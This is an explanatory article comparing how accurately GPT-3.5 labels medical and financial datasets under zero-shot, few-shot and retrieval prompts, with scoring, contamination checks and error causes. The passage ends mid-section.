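# GPT-3.5 as a data labeller in medicine and finance: zero-shot prompts compared with retrieved expert examples

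## What it means to use GPT-3.5 as a data labeller

Data labelling, or annotation, means assigning a category or an answer to each item in a collection. A labeller might mark each sentence of company news as good, bad or neutral for investors, or read the abstracts of medical papers and record whether each study found that a treatment worked. People used to do nearly all of this work, but in the early 2020s researchers and companies began to give it to large language models, which are programs that produce text in response to written instructions. GPT-3.5, a family of models that OpenAI released in late 2022 and early 2023, was among those they tried most. The user sends the model a prompt, which contains an instruction and the item to label, and stores the reply as the label. To check the labels, researchers compare them with gold labels, which are expert labels treated as correct for scoring.

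Much labelled data is used for training. A smaller model, called a student, learns from labelled items how to label new ones. *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) gives practical reasons to train a student even when the large model can already do the task. The large model needs a lot of computing power, and its owner usually keeps its parameters private, so a firm cannot run it on its own machines. Labelled data is also used to score systems. A hospital that buys software for sorting radiology reports needs some reports with known answers to check whether the software works.

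In other cases the labels are the finding. Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013), in *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, point out that surveys of investor confidence go out of date quickly, whereas the tone of financial news can track a market's mood almost as it changes. Sinha and Khandait (2020), in *Impact of News on the Commodity Market*, labelled headlines about gold, tested whether the news affected the gold price, and reported an effect still visible 24 hours later.

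Expert labels are scarce in medicine and finance. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) surveyed biomedical question sets with expert answers. The largest had fewer than 3,000 training questions, and one on Alzheimer's disease had 40. In finance, Malo and colleagues found few annotated collections, many of them reserved for their owners' use. For their own collection, sixteen people with training in finance or business spent a month labelling about 1,500 sentences each. They made roughly 24,000 judgements to settle the labels of fewer than 5,000 sentences.

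### Which models the name covers, and whether they still run

Two models matter most in the labelling literature. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022. Ding and colleagues used it and called it "GPT-3", as other papers of the time did, so the name in a paper's title may not show which model was used. The cheaper gpt-3.5-turbo followed on 1 March 2023 and went through several dated versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn all of them from its standard service, and its *Deprecations* page gives the dates.

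| Version | Shutdown date at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and -0613 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and -instruct | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, also reached by the plain name gpt-3.5-turbo | 23 October 2026 |

The last shutdown, of GPT-3.5 Turbo, went ahead as planned on 23 October 2026, according to a late November version of *OpenAI API models*, a page on the public tracker endoflife.date. An email reposted on OpenAI's forum as *Deprecation notice* gave the same date for versions that customers had fine-tuned (trained further on their own data). Microsoft, which hosted its own copies, kept the early versions somewhat longer, retiring text-davinci-003 in June 2024 and the 0301 and 0613 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2025.

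An outsider therefore cannot repeat an old GPT-3.5 labelling run in the ordinary way. OpenAI mentions that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but this is unlikely to help someone who wants to check a published table. They can still re-score labels that the original researchers saved, or send the old prompts to a newer model, though the latter is a different experiment. The name gpt-3.5-turbo is also ambiguous, because OpenAI pointed it at successive versions over the years. *Interactive Multi-fidelity Learning for Cost-effective Adaptation of Language Model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), the central study of GPT-3.5 labelling in medicine and finance, describes its labeller as "GPT-3.5-turbo", which identifies a family of models but not the version used.

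### Four datasets from medicine and finance

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on two financial and two medical datasets that other researchers had built. The "expert" labels in their study were the gold labels that came with these datasets. The sample items below are invented but follow the format of the real ones.

Financial PhraseBank consists of 4,840 sentences from English-language news about companies listed in Helsinki. The task is to label each sentence positive, negative or neutral according to its likely influence on the share price. For example, "Operating loss narrowed to EUR 1.2 mn from EUR 3.5 mn a year earlier" would have the gold label "positive". Malo and colleagues had five to eight people label each sentence and took the majority vote. They told the annotators to judge as an investor would and to use only what the sentence stated.

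Since 59.4% of the sentences are neutral, a labeller who always answered "neutral" would be right that often. The gold labels are also not fully reliable. On a sample of 150 sentences that all sixteen annotators labelled, any two of them agreed 74.9% of the time on average. They almost never confused good news with bad (98.7% agreement), but they often disagreed about whether a cheerful sentence was real good news or ordinary company self-praise. Some of the answers counted as model errors on this dataset therefore involve labels that the annotators themselves disagreed about.

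**Headline** contains 11,412 news headlines about gold from 2000 to 2019, each with nine yes-or-no tags. One tag records whether the headline is about the price. Three record whether it mentions the price going up, going down or holding steady. Four record whether it gives past or future information about the price or about something else, such as imports. The last records whether it compares gold with another asset. "Gold falls 0.6% to $1,214 an ounce" would get a yes for price, price down and past price information, and a no for the other six. A headline can get a yes for both up and down, for instance if it reports a weekly low and a monthly gain.

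Three subject experts tagged the headlines independently and resolved their differences by consensus. Their agreement was high. Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts the agreement expected by chance, was above 0.85 for every tag. For most tags, though, one answer is much more common than the other. For example, only 82 of the 11,412 headlines contain future information about something other than the price. Based on the counts that Sinha and Khandait published, a labeller who always gave the more common answer for each tag would be right about 83% of the time.

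Each PubMedQA item pairs a research question with the abstract of the paper it came from, minus the conclusion. The labeller answers yes, no or maybe. For example, the question might be "Does early physiotherapy shorten hospital stay after hip replacement?" If the abstract reported that patients who started on the day of surgery went home 1.4 days sooner than the rest, the gold label would be yes. Jin and colleagues supplied 1,000 expert-labelled items. Two M.D. candidates labelled them, and only one could see the paper's conclusion. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any item they still could not agree on.

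The correct answer is yes for 55.2% of the items, no for 33.8% and maybe for 11.0%. A person working without the conclusion scored 78.0%, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. In a sample of 200 items, 96.5% required reasoning about quantities.

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced **MedQA**, which includes 12,723 questions in English from professional medical board exams. The version Zhang and colleagues used has four options for each question. For example, a question might describe a 24-year-old woman who is not pregnant, has no fever and has had burning on urination for two days, with nitrites in her urine, and ask which drug suits her best: (A) nitrofurantoin, (B) vancomycin, (C) fluconazole or (D) aciclovir. The gold label is A. Random guessing scores 25%, and the best method available in 2020 scored 36.7%.

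Answering MedQA's exam questions is an unusual kind of labelling. In the other three datasets, each item contains the evidence for its label, and the labeller has to read it correctly. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) distinguishes PubMedQA, which supplies an abstract from which to infer the answer, from MedQA, which supplies no supporting text and so requires the labeller to know the medicine already. MedQA also has no categories for a labeller to learn, because option B in one question is unrelated to option B in another, whereas "negative" means the same thing in every PhraseBank sentence. And an organisation's backlog of unlabelled text rarely consists of multiple-choice questions. MedQA is therefore best treated as a test of GPT-3.5's medical knowledge, and only indirectly as a test of how it would label, say, clinic letters.

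### Accuracy and F1

Zhang and colleagues score the medical datasets by accuracy and the financial ones by F1. Accuracy is the share of items on which the labeller matches the gold label. It can make a labeller look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the rest, so people also use F1.

Suppose that 100 headlines need a yes or no for the tag "price up", and that the gold label is yes for 20 of them. The labeller's answers fall out like this:

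| | Gold label: yes | Gold label: no |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller answers yes | 12 | 3 |
| Labeller answers no | 8 | 77 |

Accuracy is (12 + 77) / 100, or 89%. That sounds good, but the labeller missed 8 of the 20 headlines that mattered. Two further figures bring this out. Precision is the share of the labeller's yes answers that are right, here 12 / 15 = 0.80. Recall is the share of the true yes items that the labeller found, here 12 / 20 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower figure:

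F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / 1.40 ≈ 0.69

The same calculation for the answer "no" gives 0.93. To get one figure for the whole task, a researcher can average the two scores, either weighting each by how common its answer is (weighted F1, here 0.88) or counting them equally (macro F1, here 0.81). The choice matters because a labeller that answered no to everything would have an accuracy of 80% and a weighted F1 of 0.71, but a macro F1 of only 0.44. Papers usually multiply these figures by 100.

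The table below gives the score a labeller would get on each dataset by always choosing the most common answer or, on MedQA, by guessing. The F1 scores are calculated from the published label counts.

| Dataset | Items with gold labels | Test items in Zhang and colleagues | Their measure | Score without reading the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 4,840 | 969 | F1 | 44 weighted, 25 macro (accuracy 59) |
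| Headline | 11,412 | 2,282 | weighted F1, averaged over the tags | 76 (accuracy 83) |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 500 | accuracy | 55 |
| MedQA | 12,723 | 1,273 | accuracy | 25 |

A score in the mid-seventies is therefore excellent on PubMedQA, where it approaches the human figure, and close to worthless on Headline.

### Three kinds of prompt

The same model can give different labels for the same sentence depending on what else is in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and the item, with no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt adds a few labelled examples, which are either the same every time or drawn at random. A retrieval prompt also contains labelled examples, but a program picks them afresh for each item by searching a pool of expert-labelled cases for the most similar ones. Here are the three for the PhraseBank-style sentence above, cut down to two examples each:

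| Part of the prompt | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Label the sentence positive, negative or neutral for an investor. | The same | The same |
| First example | None | "The company will open an office in Tampere in May." Neutral | "Net loss shrank to EUR 0.4 mn from EUR 2.1 mn." Positive |
| Second example | None | "Orders rose by 12% in the second quarter." Positive | "Operating loss widened to EUR 5 mn from EUR 3 mn." Negative |
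| Item to label | "Operating loss narrowed to EUR 1.2 mn from EUR 3.5 mn a year earlier." | The same | The same |

The example about the office in Tampere shows the model little more than what an answer should look like. The one about the shrinking net loss nearly reveals the answer, because it shows that the experts counted a smaller loss as good news. A zero-shot prompt needs no expert labels and a few-shot prompt needs only a handful, but a retrieval prompt depends on the quality of a pool of examples that experts must label first. "Retrieval" here means fetching only labelled cases, although in many AI systems it means fetching reference documents such as textbook pages or company filings.

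### The early studies on general text

The idea of using a model in place of human labellers came from work on everyday text. By 2021, according to *Utilising a Large Language Model to Annotate Subject Metadata* (2023), Wang and colleagues had found that models trained on labels from GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5, performed about as well as those trained on human labels across a range of language tasks.

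Ding and colleagues compared the cost and accuracy of machine and human labelling. They gave text-davinci-003 a few-shot prompt with ten labelled snippets from film reviews, had it label 3,000 more as positive or negative, and trained a small student model on the result. The student reached 87.75% accuracy, compared with 88.47% for one trained on the same number of human labels. The machine labels cost about $11 and took 14 minutes, against an estimated $221 to $300 and 1,000 minutes for people. A student trained on 6,000 machine labels, which cost about $23, was more accurate than the one trained on 3,000 human labels.

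The results were much worse on a harder task in the same paper. The model had to choose which of 64 relations, such as "head of government", linked two names in a sentence, and the prompt had room for only one example of each. Ding and colleagues tried five prompt wordings, and the student trained on the resulting labels always had an F1 below 0.2 out of 100. The training set may be partly to blame, since it had only 384 sentences, six per relation, and ChatGPT scored about 26 when it labelled the test sentences directly. But a student trained on 704 human labels, still a small set, scored 34. Ding and colleagues concluded that direct labelling suits tasks with few possible labels.

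*AnnoLLM* (March 2023) presented a method called "explain-then-annotate", meant to improve the prompt. A language model first helps to write a few-shot prompt whose examples include worked reasoning, and a model then uses that prompt to label new items. After tests on three datasets, the paper presented the system as a possible substitute for crowd workers, who label items online for small payments. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) cites other studies from that period in which ChatGPT did about as well as trained annotators and crowd workers on some sets of tweets and news articles, at lower cost.

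Most of these comparisons set the model against crowd workers on tasks that crowd workers could do. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) likewise notes that the favourable studies mostly asked for simple labels and seldom for complex judgement. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) reviews a 2023 finding that small changes to a prompt could shift the labels, and later evidence that models miss deeper context where a task needs specialised knowledge. By Ding and colleagues' rule of thumb, all four medical and financial datasets should suit GPT-3.5, since none requires choosing among more than four answers at a time. But the film-review result is weak evidence about specialist text, where the labels to match come from finance students, commodity experts and M.D. candidates.

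## How accurately GPT-3.5 labelled medical and financial text without retrieved examples

Two studies tested GPT-3.5 models on the datasets described above, or on close versions of them, while OpenAI still sold the models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) covered medicine, and *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) covered finance. Newer models do far better on one of these tests but only a little better on others, which helps to explain what the old scores measured.

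### How to run a zero-shot trial

The researcher writes one prompt template and fills it in for each item. Nori and colleagues' template introduces multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, gives the question and its lettered options, and ends with "Answer: (" so that a letter is the obvious next character. For Financial PhraseBank, Li and colleagues asked for the sentiment of the sentence and specified that the answer should be exactly "positive", "neutral" or "negative". For Headline, they asked about each tag in a separate prompt. They also tried putting all the questions about a headline into one prompt, but performance fell noticeably on three tags.

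Each reply must yield one of the permitted labels, and the simplest way to get one is to ask for it in the prompt. Ateia and Kruschwitz (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Biomedical Expert?*, told gpt-3.5-turbo to answer only yes or no, even if it was unsure. A model can still reply with a whole sentence, and the researcher must then decide whether to count the reply as an error, exclude it or ask again.

Nori and colleagues made invalid replies practically impossible. At each step a language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

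p(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

OpenAI's service let users add a fixed amount to the scores of chosen tokens. Nori and colleagues added 25 to the scores of the letters A, B, C and D. This made each letter about 72 billion times more likely relative to any other token, so the model almost always answered with one of the four. Because all four letters got the same boost, their probabilities relative to each other did not change. The drawback is that every item gets a label, even when the model might otherwise have replied that the evidence was unclear.

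Another setting, the temperature, controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The service divides the scores by the temperature before it computes the probabilities, so a low value concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token. At 0 the model takes that token, which suits labelling because the same item should get the same label every time. Ateia and Kruschwitz used 0 throughout, but warned that GPT-3.5's answers could still differ slightly from run to run.

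Sampling error also makes these results uncertain. An accuracy of about 70% has a 95% margin of error of roughly plus or minus four percentage points on a 500-item test set, and 2.5 points on one with 1,273 items, so differences of a point or two in the results below mean little.

### Results on medical questions

Nori and colleagues ran each test twice, once zero-shot and once with five examples. For each question in the second run, they picked five other questions at random from the same dataset and included their answers. Besides MedQA and PubMedQA, they used official practice material for the US medical licensing exam, bought from the board that administers it. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in per cent.

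| Test | Zero-shot | Five random examples |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, four options | 50.82 | 53.57 |
| MedQA, five options | 44.62 | 47.05 |
| Official self-assessments | 49.10 | 53.61 |
| Official sample exam | 56.91 | 58.78 |
| PubMedQA | 71.60 | 60.20 |

GPT-3.5 answered just over half of the four-option MedQA questions correctly, about twice the rate expected from random guessing. A candidate needs about 60% to pass the real exam. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) lists MedQA scores of 87% for human experts and 50.3% for the best fine-tuned model of 2022. GPT-3.5 therefore matched that model without any medical training, but neither was accurate enough to produce usable labels. Users could not have relied on GPT-3.5's confidence to identify its wrong answers, because it was often very confident when it was wrong.

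GPT-3.5 did much better zero-shot on PubMedQA, scoring 71.6%. That was about six points below both a person working under the same conditions (78.0%) and the best fine-tuned model (78.2%). Nori and colleagues cite another group's test in which InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 73.2% zero-shot, so a score in the low seventies seems typical for models of that period.

With five random examples in the prompt, however, GPT-3.5's accuracy on PubMedQA fell by more than eleven points. That is 57 more wrong answers on a test of 500 questions, too many to explain by chance. GPT-3.5 then scored only about five points higher than a labeller that answered yes to everything. GPT-4 fell by less than a point in the same comparison, from 75.2% to 74.4%. One possible reason for GPT-3.5's larger drop is that the examples put five unrelated abstracts before the relevant one.

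Nori and colleagues compared their random examples with a fixed set that a panel of clinicians had picked for an earlier study, and found a negligible difference on the datasets they could test. GPT-4 scored 74.0% on PubMedQA with the clinicians' examples and 74.4% with random ones. On four-option MedQA, it scored 82.3% with the clinicians' examples and 81.4% with random ones. The clinicians had picked examples that were good in general, not ones matched to each question.

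### Results on financial text

Li and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo as it stood in July 2023 and called it ChatGPT. Their tables also include smaller models that other researchers had fine-tuned for each task. One task, entity recognition, is to pick out every person, place and organisation named in a financial agreement. Another, relation extraction, uses a dataset called REFinD. The labeller chooses which of 22 relations links two marked items in a sentence from a company's annual or quarterly report.

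| Task | Test items | Measure | Zero-shot | With examples | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhraseBank, all sentences | 970 | accuracy | 78 | 79 (five) | 86 (FinBERT) |
| PhraseBank, unanimous sentences only | not given | accuracy | 90 | 90 (five) | 97 (FinBERT) |
| Headline | 2,114 | weighted F1 | 71.78 | 74.84 (five) | 95.36 (BERT) |
| Entity recognition | 98 | entity F1 | 29.21 | 51.52 (twenty) | 82.70 (CRF) |
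| REFinD | 4,300 | macro F1 | 20.97 | 29.53 (ten) | 56.30 (Luke) |

On **PhraseBank**, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 78% on the full dataset and 90% on an easier version. The gap reflects how far the human annotators agreed with one another. The full dataset includes every sentence on which at least half of them chose the same label, and the easier version keeps only those on which all of them did. Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, count 2,262 unanimous sentences out of 4,845, or about 47%. If Li and colleagues' test sentences had the same mix, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the disputed ones, x, would be about 67%, from 0.47 × 0.90 + 0.53 × x = 0.78. Giving it five examples barely changed its accuracy on either version.

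GPT-3.5's Headline results are weaker than they look. Its scores of 72 and 75 are close to the 76 for a labeller that ignores the headlines, though this comparison is rough because Li and colleagues had a version with only six of the nine tags. The words of a headline clearly contain enough information to assign the tags, since BERT, a small general-purpose model from 2018, reached 95 after researchers trained it on labelled headlines. Some older language models also appear to beat GPT-3.5, but Li and colleagues copied those scores from a paper that used all nine tags, so they are not comparable.

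**Entity recognition** produced the widest gap. The best system was a conditional random field (CRF), a statistical method much older and smaller than any GPT model. It scored 82.7 when trained on agreements similar to the test documents, but only 17.2 when trained on general text, which was the worst result and below GPT-3.5's zero-shot score. GPT-3.5 gained 22 points from twenty examples, by far its largest gain in the table, though a test of 98 items leaves considerable uncertainty.

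On REFinD, ten examples raised GPT-3.5's score by less than nine points, to about half the fine-tuned model's. Macro F1 is a harsh measure here because it counts all 22 categories equally. With the same zero-shot prompt, GPT-4 scored 42.29, twice as high as GPT-3.5 but 14 points below the fine-tuned model.

### Why the field is a poor guide to accuracy

The gap between zero-shot GPT-3.5 and the fine-tuned model ranges from zero on MedQA to more than 50 points on entity recognition. Every test above uses specialised text, so this variation does not support a general claim that GPT-3.5 was bad at medicine or finance. The gap is a fairer comparison than the raw scores, which use different measures, but it also depends on how good the fine-tuned model was.

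Knowledge of finance cannot explain the entity recognition result, because recognising a person's or company's name in a loan agreement takes little of it. Li and colleagues also tested tweets about particular stocks, which are full of slang and market talk, and GPT-3.5 scored within four points of the fine-tuned model on them (a weighted F1 of 68.6 against 72.0).

ChatGPT also did poorly at extracting relations from ordinary text. Its F1 was about 26 on Ding and colleagues' 64 relations, not much better than the 21 on REFinD. The datasets and scoring differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that relation extraction was hard for these models in any field. GPT-3.5 could, however, do well on specialised text when the prompt supplied the evidence. Ateia and Kruschwitz entered it in a 2023 biomedical question-answering challenge, gave it passages that experts had selected, and found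 it competitive with the leading systems.

Li and colleagues instead explain the results by task difficulty and required knowledge. They class sentiment and headline tasks as easy and requiring little knowledge, and entity recognition, relation extraction and question answering as hard and requiring a lot. Because difficulty and required knowledge rise together across these tasks, we cannot tell from their scores which of the two lowered GPT-3.5's performance. The headline task also fits their scheme poorly, because GPT-3.5 trailed the fine-tuned model by 24 points on a task they class as easy.

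The type of task is a better predictor of accuracy. GPT-3.5 did best when it chose among a few answers with everyday meanings and the evidence was in the text. It did worst when it had to copy exact stretches of text or choose among many narrow categories. MedQA was the only dataset where missing knowledge was clearly the main obstacle.

Part of the shortfall may also come from the tests. Matlin (2025), which introduces a set of financial tests called FLaME, argues that gaps in earlier evaluation methods led people to underestimate what language models could do with financial text. Li and colleagues list a single zero-shot wording for each dataset, and GPT-3.5 might have scored higher with a different one.

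### Where models of 2025 and 2026 stand

The table lists GPT-3.5's zero-shot accuracy alongside later results on the same datasets. The prompts differ between studies, and many newer models reason at length before answering.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 in 2023 | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, four options | 50.8 | 94.7 (Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| PubMedQA | 71.6 | 81.6 (Qwen 3.7 Plus) |
| PhraseBank, all sentences | 78 | 80.7 (GPT-5), 82.9 (GPT-4o mini) |
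| PhraseBank, unanimous sentences | 90 | 93.5 (GPT-5), 95.2 (GPT-4o mini) |

Newer models have nearly solved MedQA. The medical figures in the table come from Nananukul and Kejriwal, who tested fourteen models in September 2026. Even the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 67.5%, well above GPT-3.5. Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, scored 91.9%. The zero-shot test in *MedPRMBench* (2026), where the model may output only a letter, is the closest match to Nori and colleagues' format. GPT-5.4 scored 92.1% on this test. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs MedQA on new models, and its archived page, *MedQA* (2026), ranks OpenAI's o1 first, at 96.5%.

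These scores depend partly on the multiple-choice format. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from MedQA and two similar exam sets and asked for free-text answers, the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. A high MedQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model could, for example, write the correct diagnosis on a patient's record without a list of options.

Scores on PubMedQA have risen much less. The best score of 2026 is ten points above GPT-3.5's and less than half a point above the 81.2% that Nananukul and Kejriwal list for GPT-4 in 2023. The gold labels may be part of the reason. Twelve models all disagreed with the gold label on the same 42 of the 500 questions, and on most of these they agreed on another answer. One question asks whether a particular disability score alone adequately measures how stroke patients fare. The gold label is yes, and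 all twelve models answered no. Other cases depend on whether a qualified finding counts as yes or maybe. The labels are doubtful but not proven wrong, because no clinicians reviewed these items and models that learned from similar web text can share a mistake.

Progress on PhraseBank has been slight. The later figures in the table come from *FinSentLLM* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the central study. GPT-5 did a little worse than the smaller and older GPT-4o mini. In *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026), two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, reached 80.4% on the full dataset, level with GPT-5.

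Disagreement among the annotators again accounts for much of this. Vamvourellis and Mehta found that GPT-4o's macro F1 fell from 0.895 on unanimous sentences to 0.561 on those where only 50 to 65% of annotators agreed. Asking GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 to reason step by step lowered the scores at every level of agreement, and more reasoning cannot recover a label that depended on which annotators saw the sentence. However, FinGPT, a model adapted to finance, scored 92% on the full dataset in *Can News Predict the Market?*, so training can close some of the gap between general models and the gold labels.

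Extraction remained a weakness in models after GPT-3.5. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) extended an earlier benchmark by Chen and colleagues to newer models. GPT-5 scored 95.6% on MedQA, but with five examples its F1 for marking disease names in abstracts was only 0.691, compared with 0.909 for the best fine-tuned model. The gap was smaller for chemical names (0.886 zero-shot against 0.950), and GPT-4o matched the fine-tuned model on drug interactions. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these results are more than a year old.

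### Whether the models had already seen the test items

All four datasets were on the public web before GPT-3.5 came out, and companies train language models largely on web text. If a test question and its answer were in the training data, the model may recall the answer without being able to work it out. Researchers call this leakage or contamination. It matters especially to anyone labelling private documents. Nobody has labelled that text yet, so the model cannot have memorised the labels, and it will be less accurate than it was on a leaked test.

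OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in the output. Nori and colleagues devised a test for this, which works as follows:

1. Split each test item in half.
2. Give the model the first half, with the temperature at 0, and have it generate as many tokens as the second half contains.
3. Count the single-character changes needed to turn the generated text into the real second half. This count is the Levenshtein distance.
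4. Compute the similarity as 1 − (distance / largest possible distance), and treat 0.95 or more as a near-exact match.

If the real second half has 200 characters and the generated text differs from it in 8 of them, the similarity is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96, which counts as a match. A model is very unlikely to guess the wording of a long question that closely, so a match is strong evidence that it had memorised the item. A model can also learn from a text without being able to recite it, so the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the model never saw the item.

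GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a popular reading-comprehension dataset, with 99% overlap in 17% of cases. On the paywalled official licensing-exam material, the overlap never reached 50%. Nori and colleagues published no such results for GPT-3.5 or for MedQA, so their findings don't show whether GPT-3.5 had memorised MedQA questions.

GPT-3.5 scored 50.8% on MedQA, and 49.1% and 56.9% on the two official sets of paywalled questions. If leaked answers had raised its MedQA score substantially, it should have done much better on MedQA than on the paywalled sets, especially since some of the paywalled questions refer to images the model could not see. The sets may differ in difficulty in other ways, so this evidence is indirect, but it shows no sign of a large boost from leaked answers.

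Nananukul and Kejriwal tested current models for memorisation in a different way, by showing each model only the four answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions from MedQA and two similar sets, and the weakest model on 9.3%. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the rest. If memorisation caused this whole 7.4-point gap, it would add only about two points (0.268 × 7.4) to the overall score of a model like Qwen 3.7 Plus. The true effect could be smaller, because questions that are easy to answer are also easier to reconstruct, or larger, because a model may have seen questions that it cannot reconstruct. The test does not work on PubMedQA, where the options are always yes, no and maybe.

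In finance, overlap between training and test data is sometimes documented. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, Bisharat and Hean (2026) tested RoBERTa-Large-Financial on the PhraseBank sentences on which all annotators agreed. The model scored 99.9%, but its developers had fine-tuned it on PhraseBank. FinBERT-Tone, whose developers used analysts' reports instead, scored 91.7%, about the same as Qwen 2.5, a small general-purpose model with no financial fine-tuning. Another version of FinBERT, FinBERT-Prosus, was trained on 3,101 PhraseBank sentences, according to Vamvourellis and Mehta. If it is tested on the full dataset, almost two thirds of the test sentences and their labels were in its training data.

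## Why instructions and a few arbitrary examples fall short

Zhang and colleagues say GPT-3.5 labels Headline and MedQA poorly because it "lacks domain knowledge", but its scores only show how many labels were wrong. The explanation fits MedQA, which tests medical facts, but fits Headline badly, because it takes little knowledge of gold to see whether a headline mentions a falling price. The remedy depends on the cause. A newer model may know a fact that GPT-3.5 lacked, but it cannot work out a rule that one team of annotators made up for one dataset.

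### Four causes of a wrong label

A label can be wrong for at least four reasons. The model may lack a fact the label depends on, such as what a drug treats. It may have the facts but not the label convention, a rule of the dataset that a knowledgeable outsider could not guess. The item may be ambiguous, so that experts disagree and the gold label records whichever view prevailed. Or something unrelated to the item, such as the order of the examples in the prompt, may bias the model towards one answer.

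A researcher can look for these causes in a sample of errors by asking the model follow-up questions, comparing the experts' individual labels and rerunning items with a slightly different prompt.

| Cause | Sign in a sample of errors | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The model also gets a direct question about the fact wrong, and stating the fact in the prompt corrects the label | A newer model, or the fact itself in the prompt |
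| Unknown label convention | The model gets the facts right, but makes the same mistake on many items of the same kind | The written rule, or examples labelled by the dataset's own experts |
| Ambiguity | The errors cluster on items that the experts themselves labelled differently | More expert opinions per item, a clearer definition, or a separate label for unclear cases |
| Prompt effect | The label changes when the examples or answer options change places | Balanced examples, several versions of the prompt, or a correction for the model's preference |

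Suppose GPT-3.5 has to label whether a clinic note shows treatment for diabetes, and the note reads "Continue tirzepatide 5 mg weekly, review in three months." The gold label, set by experts, is yes, but GPT-3.5 answers no. To find out why, a researcher can ask the model in a separate prompt what tirzepatide treats. If the model gets this wrong, but answers yes once the prompt states that tirzepatide is a diabetes drug, it was missing a fact. That would be unsurprising, since US regulators first approved the drug in May 2022. If the model describes the drug correctly, its "no" is defensible, because doctors also prescribe tirzepatide for weight loss and the note does not mention diabetes. The experts had decided that the prescription alone was enough for a yes, but nothing in the prompt showed this.

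The financial example uses FOMC, a real dataset of sentences about US monetary policy. A sentence is hawkish if it points to tighter policy, dovish if it points to easier policy, and otherwise neutral. In an invented example, GPT-3.5 labels the sentence "Growth in the euro area had picked up, and inflation there had moved higher" as hawkish. This makes economic sense because central banks usually respond to inflation by raising interest rates. But the gold label is neutral, because the dataset's guideline treats sentences about foreign economies as neutral unless they also concern the United States. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reprints this guideline. If GPT-3.5 makes the same mistake on other sentences about foreign economies, and adding the rule to the prompt corrects them, the missing rule caused the mistakes.

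More knowledge of economics would not have helped, and on some items it could lead to the wrong label. The same guideline treats low demand for loans as hawkish, but an economist might reasonably see it as evidence of a slowing economy and so a reason to cut rates.

### Exam knowledge and labelling skill

A model with plenty of medical knowledge can still label poorly when given only a short instruction, which is the best evidence that a general lack of knowledge isn't the cause. GPT-5 scored 95.6% on MedQA in Hou and colleagues' tests. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) had the same model mark and classify disease names in 100 medical abstracts from the NCBI Disease dataset. Its F1 was only 0.46 with a short instruction, but rose to 0.73 when they added the guidelines that the human annotators had used.

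The guidelines mostly cover which words to mark and how to classify them. A model that passes medical exams probably didn't need any medical facts they contain. For instance, when an abstract describes a family with "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature", the gold labels count each feature as a disease mention. GPT-5 tended to leave such features out, even with the original guidelines. In a development set of ten abstracts, it missed seven mentions of this general type, but only one after a rule about them was added to the guidelines. Kim and colleagues conclude that the gap usually comes from the dataset's conventions.

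The size of the problem varies by dataset, however. Guidelines added only 5 points to GPT-5's F1 on a second biomedical dataset, where it had already scored 0.80, and 2 points on a third. On NCBI Disease, GPT-5 with guidelines still scored below a fine-tuned model's 0.92, though the two were tested on different abstracts. Fine-tuning uses hundreds of labelled abstracts, which may follow conventions that the guidelines leave out.

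### Labelling with the experts' full guidelines

Tseng and colleagues tested whether written rules are enough. They took 200 items from each of five datasets with expert labels and detailed guidelines. The financial datasets were FOMC and REFinD, the dataset of relations in company reports. In the biomedical dataset, CODA-19, the labeller decides whether each segment of a COVID-19 abstract gives background, purpose, method, findings or something else. The legal datasets contain contract clauses (CUAD) and paragraphs from court decisions (FoDS).

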